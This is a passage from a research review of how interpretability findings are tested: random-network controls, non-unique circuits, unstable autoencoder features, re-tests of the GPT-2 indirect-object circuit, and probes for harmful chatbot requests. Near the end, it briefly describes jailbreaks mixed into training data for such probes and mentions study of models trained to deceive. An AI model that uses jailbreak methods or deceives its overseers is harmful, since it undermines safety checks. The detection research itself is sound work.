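If labels score equally well on random networks, a high score gives no reason to think that a feature reflects learning. A paper that offers only such scores has not established its claim, though the claim may still be right. The "trainers" feature and a feature for economic development can have the same score, and testing a random network does not show which of the two a trained model contains.

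Tests on random networks do not cast doubt on some findings. For example, Tigges and colleagues found that a trained model lost accuracy when they ablated its sentiment direction. The probes on random BERT give no reason to doubt that loss, because a network with random weights classifies reviews at about chance and so has no accuracy to lose. A probe that reads sentiment from its activations also does not show what the trained model relies on. Challenging the ablation result requires a control inside the trained model, such as removing a random direction of the same size.

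Passing a control is also limited evidence. If a probe reads sentiment better from the trained network than from a hundred random ones, then training made sentiment easier to read, but the model may not use it. Even when an intervention works in the trained model and fails in every random one, several incompatible explanations may fit the result. Comparisons with random networks cannot show which explanation is correct, a problem known as identifiability.

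## Tests of whether a method finds the true and only explanation

Researchers can check whether a method's evidence fits only one explanation by trying the method on a system people already understand completely, or on one small enough for a computer to go through the candidate explanations.

### A microprocessor with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand how they work together at every level. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated these as its behaviours.

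"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip, much as interpretability researchers ablate a component, and checked whether each of three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, but a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that the ones needed only for Donkey Kong are "Donkey Kong transistors". The experiment correctly measured a causal effect, but the effect didn't reveal the transistor's role.

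The other methods had mixed results. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording examined have no direct part in setting it. A technique that summarises the activity of all the transistors as six signals picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the results explained the processor the way engineering students learn it, as a device that fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit.

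Jonas and Kording concede that starting a game involves many operations at once, and that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. Interpretability researchers can often isolate a single behaviour, as Tigges and colleagues did with their template reviews. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to infer a component's function from one ablation, but it is weak evidence that research on neural networks will fail.

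### Two routes to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability relative to three choices: the questions an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation that count, and the measure of error. A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest average error over those questions, ignoring harmless differences such as swapped labels. A task can fail to be identifiable through underspecification or overdetermination.

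Underspecification means that many explanations fit the data. Suppose two neurons both output 1 on every favourable review in a sample and −1 on every unfavourable one. Probes that read the first neuron, the second or the average of the two are all 100% accurate on this sample, so we can't tell from it which will work on other reviews. This problem mainly affects methods that fit patterns in activations, such as probes and sparse autoencoders.

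Overdetermination means that the network itself has several routes to the same output, each sufficient alone. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, applied here to film reviews. Let X be 1 for a favourable review and 0 for an unfavourable one. Two components copy it, so A = X and B = X, and the output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1. Removing A by setting it to 0 leaves Y = B = X, so the output doesn't change. Removing only B has no effect either. A researcher who ablates one component at a time will therefore conclude that neither is necessary, even though removing both fixes the output at 0.

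The usual test of a circuit, which removes everything outside it, doesn't settle the matter either. A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair, even though the network contains both routes, and it cannot decide between A and B because they are interchangeable. To tell the three proposals apart, the researcher can set one component at a time to 1 on an unfavourable review:

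| Proposed circuit | Output without intervention | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| The actual network | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both routes matches the network in every column. Here the researcher knows which interventions to try. In a large network, a second route may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would expose it.

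### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that pass the field's own tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

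They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they tried deleting every possible set of components and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each remaining neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had exactly the effect that each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test, with 159 different placements in total.

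Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by one connection count as incompatible. XOR is also easy to explain in many ways because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise. When the team trained networks of the same size to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four gates. Even so, the two algorithms are different accounts of the computation, and both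 received a perfect score.

Nobody can run a complete search on a language model. Méloux and colleagues tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Those layers have at most three neurons each, so the result shows that the problem occurs with realistic data but provides little evidence about the effect of size. Language models have far more spare capacity than these networks, but also far more tasks to fit into it. The experiments suggest that spare capacity increases the number of competing explanations, while additional tasks reduce it.

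### Choosing between circuits

When several circuits pass, researchers need a score to choose between them, and they can test the score on networks whose circuit they know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, each trained to contain a known circuit. One method, ACDC, uses activation patching to decide which connections to remove. In the benchmark's original tests, ACDC found the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing did, and about as well as EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

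*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four discovery methods on ten of these networks and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answers as the full model on new prompts. Circuits from EAP-IG matched 99.7% to 100% of the model's answers, depending on the task. The known circuits, which were the same size, matched 97.3% to 100% and scored below the EAP-IG average on nine of the ten tasks. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's answers better than the circuit that the benchmark's builders put there, so high agreement does not show that a method has found the real circuit.

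Geng and colleagues mainly studied faithfulness scores, which they calculated by replacing the signals from outside a circuit and comparing its output probabilities with the full model's. For pairs of equally large circuits, they checked whether the one with the higher score also reproduced the model's behaviour better on new prompts. On four tasks in ordinary language models, with replacement signals taken from other prompts, the circuit with the higher score did worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Most of these gaps were small, averaging 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or one or two answers in a hundred.

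Replacing the signals with zeros can cause much larger errors. On one *InterpBench* task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered copies. The worse circuit scored better in 71.7% of comparisons, and its agreement with the model was 61 points lower on average.

Their explanation is that the replacement signals give the circuit's components inputs they would not receive in the intact model, so a circuit may score well because it happens to work with those inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score ranked wrongly and restored some of the model's own signals. In 96 pairs, the score then favoured the better circuit. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and counted a success if any of them worked on two separate sets of prompts. This is good evidence that replacement signals can cause wrong rankings, but it doesn't show that restoring signals usually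 improves a ranking.

The "better" circuit in this study is the one whose outputs are closer to the model's when signals from other prompts again replace everything outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues therefore show that two measures of behaviour can disagree, which is a problem for anyone who relies on only one. They have not directly tested whether either circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

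### Features that change with the random seed

The same question applies to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the weights that detect them and in the directions that represent them.

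Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and giving the autoencoders more features reduced it. Some unmatched features had convincing labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

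Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differed. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more often about surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

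Although the unstable features did not reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two autoencoders may learn different directions that describe the same plane, just as a traveller can describe any position on a map by its distances north and east of a starting point or by its distances north-east and north-west.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for all unstable features in real models.

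Even a feature that reappears in every run may not be a basic unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that basic units would have to be unique, complete and indivisible. They tested completeness by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had missed information.

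However, a larger dictionary is not necessarily closer to the basic units. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so it favours the nine combinations over the six simpler parts. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is evidence about the dictionary and doesn't establish that the model itself represents Einstein by combining those parts.

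### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Researchers can respond to these results by accepting fewer kinds of explanation. They often limit probes or alignment maps to simple functions, which works best against underspecification. With sparse autoencoders, such restrictions can reduce how much of the model's activity is captured. Most of the unstable features above came from a type of autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the older type, which penalises the sum of the activations, had under 1% unstable features, but at a similar sparsity it captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations instead of 89%. Building a dictionary from features that recur across many runs avoided this loss but required training several autoencoders first.

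Researchers also need a reason for restricting which explanations they consider. If they consider only one kind of algorithm and find a single match, it may be unique only because they excluded the other kinds. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is a sufficient reason, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra neuron.

Richer interventions are the main remedy for overdetermination. Adding tests can only reduce the set of explanations that pass all of them perfectly, and in the two-route network only one remained. This isn't guaranteed elsewhere, since all 159 placements in the XOR network had passed a demanding intervention test. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria instead of one.

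The remaining option is to accept several descriptions. Some may be compatible because they cover different behaviours or different levels of detail. Even rival descriptions can be harmless. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that suits the task.

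Explanations of neural networks are not always interchangeable in this way. Someone who believes that the two-route network uses only A will predict its verdict correctly on every review, and can force a favourable verdict by setting A to 1. But they can't prevent favourable verdicts by removing A, because B still carries the information. The incomplete explanation therefore fails for repairs that depend on there being no other route.

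Non-uniqueness defeats the claim to have found the one true mechanism, and it also undermines any use that requires a complete list of features. According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers hope to enumerate all of a model's features, which might let them verify, for example, that the model will never lie. A single dictionary cannot provide that list if a third of its features are missing from eight others trained in the same way, since those eight presumably contain features that it lacks. The same dictionary could still supply a feature that detects hostile film reviews, and an engineer could test that feature on new reviews without knowing whether another autoencoder would have found it.

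## Re-tests of published circuits and feature labels

Researchers have also re-tested individual findings, often on the same model and task. The main example is a circuit for the task of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this circuit the most studied in any language model.

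### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it converts scores into probabilities. The model gave the right name the higher score on 99.3% of prompts. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

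Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, rules out the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. Another group, the backup name movers, takes over if someone ablates the name movers.

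The team checked the circuit against three criteria:

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the full model. The team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names and so have no right answer. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original.
- Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one setting. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value.
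- Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. It guards against overdetermination, where the model has a second route that the circuit leaves out.

Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or a group at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is nearly the full model's entire logit difference. They also left the MLP layers, which process each word position separately, switched on and did not explain them. They claimed that the circuit does most of the task, not that it is the whole mechanism.

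A prediction from their account also held up. If the model rules out a name because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the wrong name scored higher on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When they repeated "John" once more instead, the rate was 0.4%. The team conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

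### How the faithfulness score depends on the test

A model may still show some preference for the right name after researchers ablate every component they are studying. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use a faithfulness score that corrects for this:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference, F(M) is the full model's, and F(∅) is the average logit difference when everything is ablated. With invented values of 3.1, 3.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.9/3.3, or 0.88. If F(∅) were 2.0, the same circuit would score only 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, because most of its logit difference would remain with everything ablated. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

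Miller and colleagues used Wang's simpler percentage, which leaves out F(∅). They kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed details of the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Take replacement activations from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
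| Ablate at every word position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average the replacement activations over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the subject first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

The circuit's score depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. In an invented example, the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average, 2, by the model's, 2.25, gives a score of 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A prompt on which the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate this second kind of average, and the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent on a few real prompts. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model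 on average but not on many individual prompts.

The IOI circuit is a set of connections at particular word positions, so the most direct test ablates connections separately at each position. The median score on that test was well over 100%. The 87% figure therefore depends on the testing method as well as the circuit. Scores from different papers should also be compared cautiously, because Miller and colleagues found that no two of the seven earlier studies they examined had used the same procedure.

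Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, which also removes information that is the same in every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. It therefore tests everything involved in producing the right name. Mean ablation replaces the output with an average, which keeps that shared information and removes only what distinguishes one prompt from another, so it tests only the choice between names.

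Miller and colleagues confirmed that this choice matters by studying two tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so that the correct circuits were known. Three automated methods had seemed to miss parts of these circuits. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, whereas the methods used replacements from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuits by the same kind of replacement, all three methods recovered them perfectly. These results undermine the idea that a circuit has a single faithfulness score, but they do not show that Wang and colleagues were wrong about what the name movers or S-inhibition heads do.

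### A direction that works without being used

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and several researchers have looked for a direction in activation space that carries this signal. One method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model may not normally use the resulting direction.

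They illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

Suppose a researcher runs this network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, along a direction halfway between the first two neurons. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first neuron, but the patch spreads the difference over both neurons. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron would have given the same output, so the researcher could easily conclude that the trained direction carries the signal.

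Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, to make the model give the wrong name. They compared the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, with an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
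|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching along the direction in the MLP layer had a large effect on the logit difference, although patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the team removed the part of it that doesn't affect the layer's output. A successful patch along a trained direction therefore doesn't by itself show where a model represents something. The residual-stream result, however, supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the model passes the name's position from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

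The researchers who developed distributed alignment search objected to calling this an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the same check to the third neuron in the copying network. Removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output left only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output reached 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered correct.

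Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap the roles of the two directions. They argued that real models are different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

The two teams also disagreed about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch can halve the logit difference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect of about 50% each would together change the answer.

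Wu and colleagues had a stronger objection to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, which was on factual recall. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may have only returned the other prompt's answer and probably would not work on other facts.

On the IOI task, the teams agree about where the signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream, but only 4% by patching the MLP layer. Their toy example shows that the check for an unused direction isn't reliable alone. But in GPT-2 small, patching the whole layer failed, which is separate evidence that the model does not rely on that layer for the name's position.

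Wu and colleagues also tested individual heads in layer 8, which contains two of the four S-inhibition heads. Leaving out either of these two weakened the signal more than leaving out any other head in the layer, which fits Wang and colleagues' account. But a direction trained on the two together changed less than 20% of answers. The full effect required all the heads in the layer, so the signal extends to heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit.

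### Errors that the circuit leaves out

GPT-2 small occasionally gives the wrong name, and a full account of its behaviour should explain when. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's choices with the choices made by Wang and colleagues' circuit and by three circuits found with automated methods. They replaced everything outside each circuit with averages and scored the prompts the model got right separately from those it got wrong.

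| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep | 98.3% | 11.4% |

An overall score would hide this failure because the model rarely makes errors. It answered 884 of 100,000 test prompts wrongly. At the rates above, the 26-head circuit matches the model on about 98,620 of the 99,116 prompts the model answered correctly and 134 of the 884 it answered wrongly, so overall agreement is 98.8%. Agreement would be 98.6% if the circuit reproduced none of the errors and 99.5% if it reproduced all of them. The circuit's corrected faithfulness score of 0.956 hides the failure too.

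A circuit may fail to reproduce a model's errors because they are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had favoured by an equally small margin. The 26-head circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors, so close calls do not explain its failure. They do explain some other cases, such as a circuit in a Llama model answering science questions, where the gap between correct answers and errors disappeared once the margins matched.

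Not every circuit has this weakness. On a task of completing documentation for Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. The choice of ablation affects the results here too. When the replacement activations came from individual prompts instead of averages, the 26-head IOI circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%.

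Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the IOI circuit was missing. They restored 63 more combinations of head and word position and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Circuits enlarged with random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name reproduced 20.4%.

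The enlarged circuit newly reproduced the model's errors on 137 prompts, and many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Courtney "gave a bone to", and the model wrongly continued with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The team replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of those 137 prompts.

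On 120 of the 137 prompts, the team could make the original circuit choose the wrong name by changing only the signal that its S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The roles Wang and colleagues assigned to these heads therefore help explain the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, but the 26-head circuit omits inputs that determine when the mistakes happen. Wang and colleagues had measured only average performance and never claimed that their circuit reproduced errors.

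### Head roles that do not carry over to other prompts

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head when ablating it damages a behaviour, a probe can read relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth test. If a head carries an instruction such as "add", copying its activation into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

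In a Qwen model doing arithmetic with clock times, one head passed the first three tests. Restoring its activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage that ablation had caused. Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21. But in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation, copying raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.34. The head apparently passed on general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

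Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that passed the first three tests and were needed mainly while the model processed the prompt. None passed the fourth test, so the claim that they carry a reusable instruction lacks support, although they clearly matter to the behaviour.

Failure to transfer does not prove that no such instruction exists. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. To check that the method could detect a reusable instruction, Quirke added a known task direction to a prompt that left the task unclear, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, and the heads were tested with prompts of that kind.

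Quirke did not re-test the IOI heads. The position signal in that circuit passed a similar test, in which Makelov and colleagues changed 74.8% of answers by patching the signal from one prompt into another. But their prompts were nearly identical, and they patched the residual stream instead of a single head.

### Circuits that vary with the data and the method

The circuits themselves can also change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux and colleagues studied this variation in a second 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. According to Quirke, they found that estimates of a component's causal effect vary greatly between inputs, so common methods find different circuits when the inputs or settings change slightly. A circuit from a single search is therefore an estimate, and readers need to know how much the result varies across repeated searches.

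In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied claims that two networks share a circuit. They trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs and compared the circuits of an ordinary version with those of a version in which most weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than chance, when they compared groups of connections, but much more when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

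Much of that higher overlap came from how they broke ties. If many heads have equal scores, a fixed rule for choosing among them can pick the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

Other findings in the study were more stable. The team ranked several training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed consistent when they re-extracted their most compact circuit. They also ablated components found in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. In a model with mostly zero weights, this reduced accuracy on the combined proofs and largely preserved it on the simpler ones. Unlike a count of shared heads, the ablation supports a claim about what those components do.

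### Labels that depend on the text

Researchers often label a neuron or feature after reading the passages that activate it most, so the label can depend on which passages they search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). According to a summary by Makelov and colleagues, the passages that activate a neuron most can suggest conflicting meanings in different datasets, because the neuron may respond to several things.

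If the polysemantic unit in the film-review model responds to praise, French surnames and dates, for example, researchers who search a collection of reviews might label it "praise", while researchers who search an encyclopedia might label it "dates". Each label correctly describes the strongest activations in one collection, but not everything the unit responds to. Neither team would discover the mistake by reading more passages from its own collection.

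A label may accurately describe when a neuron is active but reveal little about the neuron's effect on the model. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues re-tested this approach in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Wu and colleagues report that some activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no causal effect on tasks that use the concept. An engineer who edits such a neuron to change how the model handles the concept may see no effect.

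## Comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks

An interpretability method can work and still have no practical advantage over a simpler method. Suppose an autoencoder feature in the film-review model flags 95 of 100 hostile reviews, and a list of common insults flags 96. The feature may be real and accurately labeled, but someone who only wants to catch hostile reviews has no reason to train the autoencoder.

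### Two early comparisons

Researchers who study image classifiers often use feature visualisation, in which a computer generates a synthetic image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well these images help people predict what activates a unit. Participants looked at reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 92% of the time with ordinary dataset photographs that strongly activate the unit.

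In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for editing facts. Earlier researchers had used activation patching to locate facts in particular layers of a language model, then edited the weights in those layers to change the facts. Hase and colleagues found that edits often worked just as well in other layers. For overwriting one fact with another, the patching results were essentially no help in choosing a layer, and an engineer would have done better to pick the layer that works best on average. Patching may still correctly show where restoring information matters, even though this doesn't tell an engineer where to edit.

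### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders on a task that matters to safety teams, recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. The group had put a lot of work into the method and reasoned that, if it was a real advance, it should already help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability.

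They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. A jailbroken request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

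The team mainly wanted to know how well each classifier would handle unfamiliar prompts. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with unseen jailbreaks and harmless rewordings. They compared a baseline, an ordinary linear probe on all the activations, with a probe that could read only a few autoencoder features. They expected the second probe to generalise better because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

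They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features could, and they classified new prompts of the familiar kind almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

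Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained a full linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore somewhat understates what the autoencoders contributed.

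After this work, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for the time being, but kept them as one tool among several. Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed course without the negative results other groups were getting on probing, steering and removing knowledge. People sometimes cite this work as the point at which DeepMind gave up mechanistic interpretability, but the team still considered interpreting the concepts in a model's activations a crucial problem. It also planned to study how models differ from one another, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. The team's later change of strategy was broader.

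Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether autoencoders find the right concepts, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce a classifier that generalises better than an ordinary probe. He thinks it tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that in hindsight they are unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant ones, and the results don't show which. If Marks is right, the experiment doesn't count against the claim that autoencoders describe a model well, but it still counts against using them to detect harmful requests.

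### Probing with scarce, noisy or shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders more broadly than a single task allows, using 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They looked for conditions where autoencoders should have an advantage, such as scarce or mislabeled data, since a probe that can choose among meaningful features should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead with wrong labels.

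Kantamneni and colleagues also avoided choosing a winner by its test score, because the best of a dozen autoencoder probes will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. They imagined an engineer who has five standard methods, picks the one that scores best on validation data, and then uses it on the test data. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve the engineer's results.

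| Condition | What the team varied | Result |
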